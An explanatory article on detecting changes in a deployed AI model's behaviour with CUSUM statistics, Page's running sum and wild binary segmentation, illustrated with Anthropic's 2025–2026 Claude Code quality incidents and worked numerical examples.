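# Detecting changes in a deployed AI model's behaviour with CUSUM and wild binary segmentation, and finding which metrics moved

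## What is being monitored, and what counts as a change in behaviour?

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics that tries to find when a sequence of measurements starts to follow a different pattern. It grew out of factory inspection in the 1950s, and some statisticians now recommend it for deployed AI models, which are models already in use. The operator of such a model usually has many measurements, such as the share of test tasks it passes each day, how often it refuses requests, how long its answers are and how many seconds they take. Two methods look suited to these records. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) statistic compares the average of a series before and after every possible dividing day. Wild binary segmentation repeats that comparison on many random stretches of the series, which helps when there are several changes. Whether an operator can use these methods to detect that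 behaviour has changed, on what day, and in which of dozens of metrics depends on both the mathematics and what the metrics measure.

In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks, by the count in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), that Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code had got worse, but the symptoms they described varied widely. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three separate changes the company had made to the product.

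On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", the setting that governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium, because in high mode the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. It restored the old default on 7 April. On 26 March, it released an efficiency measure intended to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Both changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. On 16 April, together with the new Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt (the product's standing instructions to the model) limiting the text between actions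 to 25 words and most final answers to 100. This made the code from all three models worse, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not programmers who called the models directly through the API, Anthropic's interface for other software.

Anthropic wrote that each change affected "a different slice of traffic on a different schedule", so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The first change did not affect users who had chosen an effort level by hand, and the second did not affect users who never left a session idle for an hour. These two changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, but on 12 April a user with an up-to-date version was affected by none of the three. A daily quality score averaged over all users could have had six steps within seven weeks, three down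 and three up, each made smaller by the users that change did not affect.

Anthropic began to investigate in early March. At first it could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in user feedback, and neither its own staff's use of the product nor its evaluations, which are sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, reproduced the problems. The reasons differed for each change. For the effort setting, the evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium, but Anthropic had judged the gain in speed to be worth it. The deletion bug appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find; one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. The prompt line had gone through several weeks of internal testing with no regression in the evaluations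 that Anthropic chose to run. Investigators later removed prompt lines one at a time and scored the results on a broader set of evaluations, one of which then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Something similar had happened in August and September 2025, when three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers. One of them, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in its worst hour (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). Then, too, the evaluations had failed to capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, according to Anthropic's postmortem (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*, 2025).

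### Where the numbers come from

None of the 2026 changes altered the model's weights, the learned numerical values that make up the model. An operator who only checks that the model version is the same as last month will therefore miss many changes. A provider can replace the weights behind an unchanged product name, but someone can also rewrite a prompt, alter a setting such as reasoning effort, or introduce a fault into the serving software, the code that turns a request into an answer on particular hardware. Two of the 2025 bugs were in the serving software. One was a misconfigured server, and the other was an error in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. All of these changes look alike to the user and in a graph of daily scores.

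The graph itself is a metric series: one number about the deployed system, recorded at regular times. Such series come from two places.

One way to monitor a model is to test it repeatedly on fixed tasks. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a public benchmark of about 100 pass-or-fail tests in 11 suites, from naming a bird in a photograph to decoding a cipher. It runs every day for most of the models it covers, and less often for the expensive ones. Each run sends exactly the same input and accepts only an exact match with the right answer. The benchmark also records cost, time and the amount of text produced. Because the questions stay the same, any change in the score must come from the system or from chance, and chance causes much of it. In the second half of August 2026, every model's score fluctuated from day to day, enough for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6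 Sol to swap places. In an earlier trial, from 20 to 28 July, the researchers saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol had got worse, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after deployment. This is encouraging, but nine days of noisy scores are weak evidence, and the researchers only suggest the connection.

A fixed evaluation can also miss changes that don't affect the route it uses to reach the model. GardenBench sends single questions through the API. If it had been running in March 2026, it would have missed the problem in Claude Code, because the API was working normally and a single-question test never leaves a session idle for an hour.

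The other source is telemetry, the records of real use, such as response length, latency, refusals, how often users retry or correct an answer, and perhaps the scores that a judge (an AI model that scores another model's outputs) gives to a sample of conversations. During the Claude Code episode, Stella Laurenzo, a user of the product, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). InfoQ reports that Laurenzo found Claude had moved from researching first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm every claim in that audit, but the symptoms fit the three causes. Telemetry covers the stale sessions and odd configurations that no test suite includes. However, users change as well as the model, so a metric can move even when the system has not changed.

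### Why uptime alarms stay quiet

Most online services already have automatic alarms, but these can miss a decline in the quality of a model's answers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft systems with a typical alarm, which fires when more than 4% of calls to a service have failed over the past hour. Under that rule, a prompt, fluent but wrong answer counts as a success. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a decision system that had to answer within 100 to 150 milliseconds. Under heavy load, it met this limit by skipping part of its data gathering and falling back on a simpler model. Latency and error rate stayed within bounds, but the answers became more generic and occasionally wrong.

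Chen and colleagues studied incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. They found that people, either engineers or customers, had reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Users often discovered the incidents in which the model returned invalid output. Some of the gap must be due to immaturity, since 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview and many monitors were adapted from ones built for other purposes. The data are also nearly three years old. Still, better uptime monitoring alone probably wouldn't catch incidents in which the service was up but its answers were bad.

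*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives a more recent count. Its title refers to failures during which every measurement in place looks the same as it would in a healthy system. Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems and other public sources, and classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert fired and someone discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, which fits the idea that ordinary alarms work well for the failures they are designed to catch. The percentage deserves little weight because the sample is small and leans towards severe cases that reached a court or a regulator, and because Bajaj did the labelling. It also needs caution as an argument for change detection, since some of the incidents involve no change. For example, the New York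 lawyer who filed a brief with invented citations from ChatGPT in 2023 was using a model that had always been capable of inventing them, so no metric series would have shown a step.

The remaining failures begin at some date and harm quality without affecting the uptime figures. To detect them, Bajaj recommends watching the distribution of output lengths, the similarity of answers to a baseline, and task-specific measures of quality. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes treating the deployed model as a problem of statistical process control, which factories use to sample their output and stop the line when the samples drift. The operator then asks "Has the system's behavior changed?" rather than whether a particular answer is good.

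In Xie's formulation, each completed interaction yields a score Z_t, which might measure reliability or task performance. In the simplest model, the scores follow one distribution, F₀, up to an unknown time κ, and another, F₁, afterwards. The operator computes a detection statistic W_t from the scores so far and raises an alarm the first time W_t exceeds a limit b. The operator chooses b according to how many false alarms are tolerable. An alarm might lead to an audit, human review, a fallback to another system or the suspension of a feature. Xie also explains that the older literature on drift in machine learning is too narrow for this setting because it mostly concerns changes in the incoming data, whereas here the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools or its refusal policy may change too.

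The article is a position piece and reports no experiment. It leaves the two hardest jobs to the operator: choosing a score that reflects quality and learning how that score behaves when nothing is wrong. Xie concedes that real interaction streams may need a model in which each score depends on earlier ones, rather than the simple model with F₀ and F₁.

### Change-points, alarms and delays

A change-point is a time at which the distribution of a series changes. In the simplest case, a mean shift, the series fluctuates around a level μ up to the change-point and around μ + δ after it, with the same scatter throughout. Restoring the effort setting on 7 April would come close to this in a daily score. Other changes are more gradual. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) describes a bug that degraded a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August and had a larger effect from 29 August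 until it was fixed on 4 September. A method designed to detect mean shifts will probably report only one or two dates in that month.

Retrospective detection looks for change-points in a finished record and estimates when they occurred. Anthropic was in this situation in April 2026, when an estimated date was useful because an engineer can compare it with the release log. Live detection checks the data each day as they arrive and raises an alarm when a statistic exceeds a threshold. An alarm without a change is a false alarm, and the time between a real change and its alarm is the delay. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but longer delays. False alarms are already a burden in this field. Chen and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 11.0% for the AI services, compared with 3.8% for other cloud services.

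When an operator watches many metrics, a change that affects only a few of them is called a sparse change. Attribution means identifying the metrics that changed, but that alone does not identify the cause. For example, while the deletion bug was active, some users also reported reaching their usage limits unusually fast. Anthropic believes the same bug was responsible, because it kept forcing the system to reprocess text that it would otherwise have had in storage. An analyst who had correctly identified "usage per session" as a metric that moved would have had a good clue but would still have had to find the bug.

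### A running example

Suppose an operator records 40 metrics once a day for 180 days. One of them is a pass rate: each day the model attempts 50 tasks, and over the long run it passes 58% of them. If every task has the same chance of success, the daily pass rate has a standard deviation of √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The scatter would be smaller with a fixed set of tasks, some of which the model nearly always passes and others nearly never. After day 90, three of the 40 metrics, including the pass rate, drop by 0.57 of their own standard deviations and stay there for the remaining 90 days. The pass rate falls 4 points, from 58% to 54%, which is of the same order as the 3% drop that Anthropic eventually found. The other 37 metrics do not change.

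A four-point drop in the pass rate amounts to two more failed tasks a day. On about one day in three after the change, the pass rate will still be at or above its old average. A simple alarm that goes off when a day's pass rate falls three standard deviations below the baseline, to 37% or less, would fire on fewer than one in a hundred of the later days, so the record might well end before it fires. Applying a three-standard-deviation rule to all the metrics, in both directions, does not solve the problem. The record holds 7,200 daily values, and if they follow the bell curve, about 19 of them will cross the line by chance even when nothing is wrong. Merging the metrics into one overall score does not help either, because the average of all 40, each measured in its own standard deviations, moves by only about a quarter of its own daily scatter.

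Averaging over time works better. The mean of 90 daily pass rates has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, so a 4-point gap stands out clearly. But the operator may not have that much time. The harmful prompt line in Claude Code lasted four days, and a four-day average of this pass rate still has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so a 4-point drop would have gone unnoticed.

So far, the noise in the example has been independent from one day to the next and from one metric to another, and the calculations above rely on that. Real metrics can depart from this in three ways. They can be cross-correlated, meaning that different metrics tend to fluctuate together, as response length and latency do when the day's questions are hard. They can be autocorrelated, meaning that a metric's successive values tend to resemble each other, so a bad day often follows a bad day. They can also be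 non-stationary, meaning that a metric's normal level or spread changes over time, for instance because weekend users ask for different things.

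## How does CUSUM find a change in a single metric?

Statisticians use the name CUSUM for two procedures. The CUSUM statistic detects changes retrospectively, as with the 180 daily pass rates in the running example. Page's CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, detects changes live by keeping a tally of recent deviations and raising an alarm when the tally grows too large.

### Splitting a finished record

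Take a record of T days and a possible split after day τ. The CUSUM statistic for that split is

C(τ) = √( τ(T − τ) / T ) × | average of days 1 to τ − average of days τ + 1 to T |

The analyst computes C(τ) for every split and finds the largest value. If that value exceeds a threshold, the analyst declares a change and takes the τ that produced it as the estimated date.

The square root is needed because an average over fewer days is noisier. If each day's noise has standard deviation σ, the difference between the two averages has standard deviation σ × √( T / (τ(T − τ)) ), which is large when one side contains only a few days. Multiplying the difference by √( τ(T − τ) / T ) makes its standard deviation σ at every split, so the analyst can compare splits fairly.

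Six invented pass rates show the effect: 60, 58, 62, 52, 54 and 50.

| Split after day | Average before | Average after | CUSUM statistic | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 4.4 | 92.8 |
| 2 | 59.0 | 54.5 | 5.2 | 85.0 |
| 3 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 6.9 | 64.0 |
| 5 | 57.2 | 50.0 | 6.6 | 68.8 |

The split after day 3 has the largest CUSUM statistic. Splitting after day 5 gives a wider gap between averages (7.2 points) than splitting after day 4 (6 points), but a smaller CUSUM statistic, because only one day remains after day 5 to average.

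The last column shows why this search is the same as fitting a step by least squares. Around the overall average of 56, the six values have a total squared error of 112. Fitting separate averages before and after day 3 reduces this to 16, and the reduction, 96, is the square of the CUSUM statistic, 9.8. At every split, C(τ)² equals the total squared error minus the error left after fitting the step. The total is the same for every split, so the split with the largest CUSUM statistic also gives the best-fitting step, as *Wild Binary Segmentation for Multiple Change-Point Detection* (Fryzlewicz, 2014) notes. If the noise is independent and follows a bell curve with constant spread, this split is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the change date, the date that makes the observed data most probable.

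The search takes little computation. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022) point out in *Detecting A Single Change-point* that a program can store the running totals of the data once and then get each average from them in a single step.

### Where to set the threshold

Some split always has the largest CUSUM value, even in a record with no change, so we report a change only if that value exceeds a threshold. The usual threshold is σ × √(2 log T), where log is the natural logarithm. For T = 180 days, this is 3.22σ.

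The threshold contains a logarithm because CUSUM tests many splits. At any one split, the chance that bell-curve noise exceeds x standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). When x is √(2 log T), e^(−x²/2) equals 1/T, which is about small enough to offset the T − 1 chances of a false alarm. The threshold therefore rises very slowly with the length of the record. A record ten times as long, 1,800 days, would raise it only to 3.87 σ.

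Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that this argument is too pessimistic, because neighbouring splits use nearly the same data, so their CUSUM statistics tend to be large or small together. With 180 days, adding up the separate chances gives a false-alarm probability of about 23%, but the true probability is roughly 4%. They find it simplest to set the threshold by generating many records without a change, computing the largest CUSUM statistic in each, and choosing the level that only, say, 5% of them exceed. Fryzlewicz instead sets the threshold by multiplying √(2 log T) by a constant. Based on simulated records of 100 to 2,000 points, most of them with several changes, Fryzlewicz suggests a default constant of 1, but also tested 1.3.

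The operator must also estimate σ. The standard deviation of the whole record is a poor choice because a real change inflates it. A common alternative uses the differences between successive days. A single step affects only one of these differences, and one unusual value barely changes their median absolute deviation, or MAD. To compute the MAD, the operator finds the median of the differences, measures how far each difference lies from that median, and takes the median of those distances. For bell-curve data, multiplying the MAD by 1.48 estimates the standard deviation of the differences. Dividing by √2 then gives an estimate of σ, because each difference contains two days' noise.

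This works less well for a pass rate out of 50 tasks. Every difference is then a multiple of 2 points, so the MAD is usually 6 or 8 and the estimate of σ is 6.3 or 8.4 points, compared with a true value of 7 in the running example. That rounding alone can decide whether the test finds the change, so an operator with so few tasks per day might do better to calculate σ from the pass rate itself. Positive autocorrelation also makes the MAD estimate too low.

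### The running example

At the true split, after day 90, the weight is √(90 × 90 / 180), or 6.7. Multiplying it by the drop of 0.57 standard deviations gives an expected CUSUM statistic of about 3.8 σ, which is only slightly above the threshold of 3.2 σ. The statistic at that split has a standard deviation of one σ across records, so it will exceed the threshold about 73% of the time. Other splits near day 90 can also exceed it, which slightly raises the chance of detecting the change. With Fryzlewicz's stricter constant of 1.3, the threshold would be 4.2 σ, and the test would probably miss the change more than half the time.

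By the usual large-sample approximation, the estimated date is within about five days of the true date half the time, and within about a month 95% of the time. An operator who compares the estimate with a release log should therefore look at several weeks of releases. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz explain that a longer record makes a change easier to detect but hardly improves its estimated date, because the days closest to the change carry most of the information about when it happened.

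The estimated size of a drop tends to be too large, because the test reports a drop only when noise has not hidden it and picks the split where the drop looks biggest. In one simulation, with a change of half a standard deviation in the middle of 100 observations, the test found the change about half the time and overestimated its size by 62% on average. With 400 observations, the overestimate was 7.4%.

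A recent change is much harder to find. If the same drop had happened after day 170, leaving ten days of data, the expected statistic would be 1.75 σ. With four days of data, which is how long the harmful prompt line stayed in Claude Code, it would be 1.1 σ. In a 180-day record, the drop must have lasted about 42 days before the expected statistic reaches the threshold. A smaller daily test also makes a change harder to find. With 20 tasks a day instead of 50, the noise rises to 11 points and the expected statistic for the change at day 90 falls to 2.4 σ, which gives a detection rate of about one in five.

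All of this follows from one formula. If Δ is the drop in the pass rate p (as a fraction), m is the number of tasks per day and q is the share of the record before the change, the expected statistic in units of σ is

Δ × √( m × T × q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p)) )

The number of days and the number of tasks per day matter only through their product, apart from the slight effect of T on the threshold. Halving the drop quadruples the total number of tasks needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in the middle of the 180 days, the operator needs about 9 tasks a day for a 10-point drop, 56 for a 4-point drop, and 220 for a 2-point drop. Detecting the 4-point drop within four days would take roughly 640 tasks a day. *Data segmentation algorithms* (Cho and Kirch, 2021) gives the general rule that the detectability of a single change depends on its squared size times its distance from the nearer end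 of the record.

These numbers hold only if every task adds new information. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much the choice of tasks affects scores, using public results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Scores on 40 randomly drawn tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, close to the noise in the running example. When all 40 came from two repositories, the standard deviation rose to 9.0 points, so they gave only about as much information as 26 random tasks. A similar increase would lower the running example's expected statistic to about 3.1 σ, just below the threshold. This is a problem for an operator who draws new tasks every day from a few sources. If the tasks stay the same, the choice of sources cannot make the score fluctuate.

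An older version of the CUSUM statistic, which *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) calls the classical one, gives less weight to splits near the ends of the record than the weighted version does. Its 5% threshold does not grow with the length of the record. It would detect the change at day 90 about 87% of the time, more often than the weighted version. It would detect a change 15 days before the end only slightly more often than it raises false alarms, while the weighted version would still detect about 13% of such changes. *A new class of change point test statistics of Rényi type* (2019) gives splits near the ends even more weight by comparing the plain averages and leaving out only the most extreme splits. An operator who is mainly worried about recent changes might accept worse detection in the middle of the record, but no choice of weights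 makes up for having only a few days of data.

### Page's running sum

Page's CUSUM needs a normal level, which the operator must know or estimate in advance. To watch for a fall below 58%, the operator starts with a sum S of zero and updates it every day:

S today = max( 0, S yesterday + (58 − today's pass rate) − k )

CUSUM raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Each day it subtracts a small allowance, k, so that ordinary noise does not build up. Without this allowance and the reset at zero, the sum would wander further and further from zero even if nothing changed. k is usually half the change the operator wants to detect, here 2 points. Six invented days show how the sum behaves.

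| Day | Pass rate | 58 − pass rate − 2 | Running sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 52 | +4 | 4 |
| 3 | 54 | +2 | 6 |
| 4 | 62 | −6 | 0 |
| 5 | 48 | +8 | 8 |
| 6 | 50 | +6 | 14 |

Two bad days raise the sum to 6, then one good day resets it to zero. If an alarm followed without another reset, the operator would date the change to day 5, the day after the last zero. To detect improvements too, the operator runs a second sum with the signs reversed.

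A limit h of about 36 points would give one false alarm every 200 days on average, according to an approximation in course notes by Bourazas (2026), *Statistical Process Control*. After a real 4-point drop, S gains an average of 2 points a day, and the average delay before an alarm is about 16 days by the same approximation. A baseline estimated from 30 days of data could easily be 1.3 points too high, and false alarms would then come about every 65 days instead of every 200.

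For bell-curve noise, each day's contribution to the sum is proportional to the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of that day's value after the change divided by its probability before. A value halfway between the two levels is equally probable under both and should contribute zero, which is why k is half the change. Page had noticed that the procedure amounts to repeating Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a method for choosing between two hypotheses while data arrive, and starting again whenever the evidence favours "no change". In *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart*, Polunchenko (2016) credits George Moustakides with proving that no detector with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than Page's scheme. The proof assumes that the days are independent and that the operator knows the distributions before and after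 the change.

The simple three-standard-deviation alarm is Page's CUSUM with k set to three standard deviations and h set to zero. Since k should be half the size of the change to be detected, this alarm is best suited to a shift of six standard deviations. In the running example, that would be a fall of 42 points, to 16%. Bourazas notes that many operators run both alarms, the simple one to catch sudden collapses and CUSUM to catch small lasting shifts.

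### What the test assumes and what it misses

The calculations for the CUSUM statistic assume independent noise, constant spread and a single step. Correlation between days can raise the false-alarm rate considerably, and several changes in one record can partly cancel each other out. Whether the noise follows a bell curve matters less when both sides of the split contain many days, since averages of many values tend to follow one. Near the ends of the record, one extreme day can look like a change. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated noise with more extreme values than the bell curve allows and found extra false alarms, mostly near the start and end of the record. Ignoring splits within 25 observations of either end reduced these false alarms. This is a sensible precaution for latency, where a few very slow days are common, but changes in the last 25 days then go undetected.

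The CUSUM statistic compares averages, so it cannot detect a change that leaves the average the same. If a model started giving very short answers to half its users and very long ones to the rest, the average length could stay the same even though nearly everyone would notice a difference. Similarly, the overall pass rate does not change if the model's gains in coding cancel out its losses in arithmetic.

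*Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018) describes one remedy, a test that fits both an average and a spread to each part of the record and measures how much the fit improves. The extra flexibility raises the threshold needed to limit false alarms. In Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz's example with 1,000 observations, such a test needed a threshold of 17.3 on the squared scale to keep false alarms at 5%, compared with less than 13.8 (2 log T) for a change in the average alone. Requiring at least ten observations on each side lowered the threshold from 17.3 to 13.5.

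Another remedy is to change the metric. Cho and Kirch explain that many kinds of change become a change in the average after a suitable transformation. To detect a change in the spread of answer lengths, an operator can track each answer's squared distance from the usual length. The operator can also count rare bad outputs separately, such as replies in the wrong language, because a few of them in a thousand will hardly move an average quality score. The resulting series consists mostly of zeros, which causes other problems.

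### Rates near 0% and 100%

The noise in a pass rate of 58% is nearly bell-shaped, and its spread barely changes when the rate falls to 54%, but neither is true of the rate of a rare failure. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula for the uncertainty of a pass rate, √(p(1 − p)/N) for N questions, can understate that uncertainty. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives an uncertainty of zero, even for a test of only 20 questions. In simulations across many true pass rates, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions.

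The default threshold can fail even more badly. If 0.5% of answers are bad and the operator checks 50 a day, 78% of days have no bad answers. Almost two thirds of the day-to-day differences are then zero, so the MAD is zero. This makes the threshold zero, so the procedure reports a change regardless of the data.

A likelihood test avoids this by using the counts directly. For each split, it calculates how probable the observed counts would be with one constant rate, and how probable with separate rates before and after. Twice the logarithm of the ratio plays the role of the squared CUSUM statistic. Suppose an operator sees 8 bad answers in the first 90 days and 30 in the next 90. A constant rate would give 19 in each half, and the statistic for that split is

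2 × ( 8 log(8/19) + 30 log(30/19) ) ≈ 13.6

The squared threshold for 180 days is 2 log 180, or 10.4, so this would count as a change, though with so few events a threshold set by simulation is safer. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz compared the two approaches on 1,000 simulated records in which the average count rose from 0.075 to 0.125 halfway through. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the likelihood test for counts found the change in 50% of the records, and a test that assumes a bell curve found it in 20%. The bell-curve test needed a higher threshold because its results varied more near the ends of the records.

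The operator can also get an exact false-alarm rate without knowing the true failure rate. If nothing changed, every ordering of a given number of passes and failures is equally likely. De and Mukherjee (2020) use this in *Exact Tests for Offline Changepoint Detection in Multichannel Binary and Count Data* to calculate thresholds for both the likelihood test and the CUSUM statistic. In their simulations, exact tests clearly outperformed the large-sample CUSUM test when records were short, events were rare or the change came near an end. The difference was small with longer records and a change near the middle, so an operator with a pass rate near 58% and 180 days of data loses little by using the large-sample CUSUM test.

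Page's method also has a version for individual passes and failures. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes its use for monitoring failure rates at hospitals. The running sum is again made up of logarithms of probability ratios. When the chart is set to detect a rise in bad answers from 0.2% to 0.6%, each bad answer adds about 1.10 to the sum and each good one subtracts about 0.004, so roughly 275 good answers cancel one bad one.

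This version requires a known baseline rate, which is hard to estimate when failures are rare. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) avoids the problem by applying an exact test to every possible split each time a new observation arrives. In simulations, this method performed about as well as a CUSUM that was given the rates before and after the change. However, it is more conservative than necessary when events are rare. A detector set to average one false alarm every 500 observations did so when the event rate was 50%, but averaged one every 971 when the rate was 1%.

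## Why is one scan not enough, and what does wild binary segmentation add?

The CUSUM statistic fits a single step to the whole record, but a deployed model's record often contains several steps, because a provider that finds a fault usually repairs it, and the repair is another change. The six steps of the Claude Code episode were between 3 and 22 days apart.

Binary segmentation is the standard way to look for several changes. The analyst computes the CUSUM statistic at each possible split of the record and, if the largest value exceeds the threshold, cuts the record there. The analyst then repeats this on each part until no value exceeds the threshold. The method is quick and easy to program, but all its results depend on the first cut.

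Suppose the pass rate in the running example fell by one standard deviation (7 points) after day 75 and recovered after day 105. The best split of the whole record is at one end of the bad month, but its expected CUSUM statistic is only 1.9σ, below the 3.2σ threshold, because one side of the split mixes 30 bad days with 75 normal ones. A scan of only days 1 to 105 would have an expected statistic of 4.6σ and would probably find the drop. Binary segmentation would rarely run that narrower scan, because it searches parts of the record only after finding a change in the whole.

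Fryzlewicz gives a harder case, with 300 observations and changes at 130, 150 and 170. The two outer jumps offset the middle one. In the simulated record, the CUSUM statistic for all 300 observations peaks near 100, far from every change, but a scan of observations 101 to 200 finds the middle change. The effect is easy to calculate for a signal of this shape. Say the level rises by one σ at 130, falls by two at 150 and returns to its old value at 170. For a split at 150, the expected values are:

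| Observations scanned | Average before 150 | Average after 150 | Expected CUSUM statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 300 | +0.13σ | −0.13σ | 2.3σ |
| 101 to 200 | +0.40σ | −0.40σ | 4.0σ |
| 131 to 170 | +1.00σ | −1.00σ | 6.3σ |

The threshold for 300 observations is 3.4σ. The shortest interval uses the least data but gives the clearest result, because the middle change is the only change it contains.

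Fryzlewicz (2026), in *LABS*, recalls a 1992 proof by Venkatraman that the largest CUSUM value lies near a true change-point even when the record contains several. But in the example, cancellation has made that peak so low that noise can easily produce a higher one elsewhere. More tasks per day would reduce the noise, and with enough of them ordinary binary segmentation would find all three changes.

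Changes in the same direction cause a milder problem. Cho and Kirch show a record of 300 observations that rises by 2σ after observation 140 and by another 2σ after observation 160. The statistic is large around both dates, so the test easily detects a change but does not locate either one well. Fryzlewicz's 2014 article suggests re-estimating each date using only the data between the midpoints of the two neighbouring segments, which takes little computation and works after any method.

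### The algorithm

Wild binary segmentation (WBS) computes the CUSUM statistic on many random intervals, because some of them may contain only one change.

1. Draw M intervals by picking two days at random for each, and keep this collection throughout.
2. In every interval, compute the CUSUM statistic for each possible split.
3. Find the largest value over all intervals and all splits.
4. If that value does not exceed the threshold, stop. If it does, declare a change-point at that split and cut the record there.
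5. Go back to step 3 for the part on the left and the part on the right, each time using only the intervals that lie wholly inside that part.

The analyst can also add the whole current part as one more interval. This interval is the best choice if the part contains only one change. With M = 0, this version is ordinary binary segmentation.

In the 300-observation example, an interval close to 131–170 would give the largest statistic, about 6σ, and WBS would cut at 150. The left part then contains only the change at 130 and the right part only the change at 170, each with an expected statistic of 4.2σ. The statistics for all three changes are now above the threshold.

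Cutting the record at each detected change and discarding the intervals that cross the cut prevents most duplicate reports of the same change. Many intervals contain the same change, and noise moves their best splits by a few days, so reporting the best split of every interval that exceeds the threshold would list that change several times.

WBS adds no power when the record contains one lasting change. In the original running example, the whole record is the best interval, so the expected statistic is still 3.8σ. The thousands of other intervals only add chances of a false alarm.

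### What the theorem guarantees

Let T be the number of days, δ the shortest gap between neighbouring changes (counting the two ends of the record as changes), and f the smallest jump in units of σ. Fryzlewicz assumes independent bell-curve noise with a constant, known spread. The main condition is

√δ × f ≥ C × √(log T)

for a sufficiently large constant C. The left side is, up to a constant factor, the CUSUM statistic that the hardest change would produce in an interval of its own. The right side grows at the same rate as the largest value that noise produces. A small jump is therefore acceptable if it lasts long enough, and a short-lived one if it is big enough.

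Under this condition, with a threshold proportional to √(log T) and enough random intervals, the theorem states that WBS finds the correct number of changes with a probability that approaches one as T grows. The error in every estimated date is then at most

C′ × log T / f²

for another constant C′. If the smallest jump is half as large, the bound on the date error is four times as large.

WBS has the clearest advantage over ordinary binary segmentation when the jumps keep a fixed size as the record gets longer. The theorem then requires gaps between changes of order log T for WBS, while the corresponding result for binary segmentation requires gaps that grow faster than T^(3/4). If a 180-day record becomes ten times as long, log T rises by 44%, from 5.2 to 7.5, while T^(3/4) becomes 5.6 times as large. An operator cannot convert either rate into a number of days because the constants are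 unknown.

However, the original proof does not hold, because of "critical errors" that Wang, Yu and Rinaldo (2018) found in *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection*. They proved essentially the same rates for a restricted WBS in which no random interval is longer than a fixed multiple of the shortest gap between changes. An operator who does not know when the changes happened will not know this gap. For the original, unrestricted algorithm, Cho and Kirch list a corrected condition in which f²δ must grow faster than (T/δ)⁴ × log T. The correction makes no important difference when the gaps are a constant share of the record. But for jumps of fixed size, it requires gaps somewhat longer than order T^(4/5), which is far longer than log T. The corrected requirement for ordinary binary segmentation is stricter still.

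Kovács, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Seeded Binary Segmentation*, trace the weakness to the rule of always choosing the interval with the largest statistic, which can be a long one containing several changes. They also report that this rule often performs at least as well in simulations as alternatives with better theoretical guarantees. The errors therefore cast far more doubt on the strongest theoretical claim for WBS than on its practical use.

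Wang and colleagues show that no method can reliably locate all the changes when √δ × f is below √(log T), even in a long record. The restricted form of WBS works down to nearly that limit.

### How many intervals, and what threshold?

The number of random intervals must be large enough that every change has a suitable one. Fryzlewicz derives a sufficient number:

M ≥ (9T² / δ²) × log(T² / δ)

For 180 days, the formula gives about 210 intervals if the changes are at least 90 days apart and about 2,300 if they are at least 30 days apart. The recommended default for records of up to a few thousand observations is 5,000 intervals, which satisfies the formula in the running example if the changes are at least about three weeks apart. With 5,000 intervals, analysing a record of 2,000 observations took 1.2 seconds on a desktop computer in 2014, and different random draws of intervals gave almost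 the same answer.

Wild binary segmentation uses the same default threshold as a single scan, but its false-alarm rate is well above the single scan's 4%. A search of every interval includes the 179 pairs of neighbouring days, which alone would cause a false alarm in about one in five unchanged records. Fryzlewicz based the default constant on simulated records that averaged four or eight changes each. Almost none of them were free of changes, whereas an operator hopes most real records will be.

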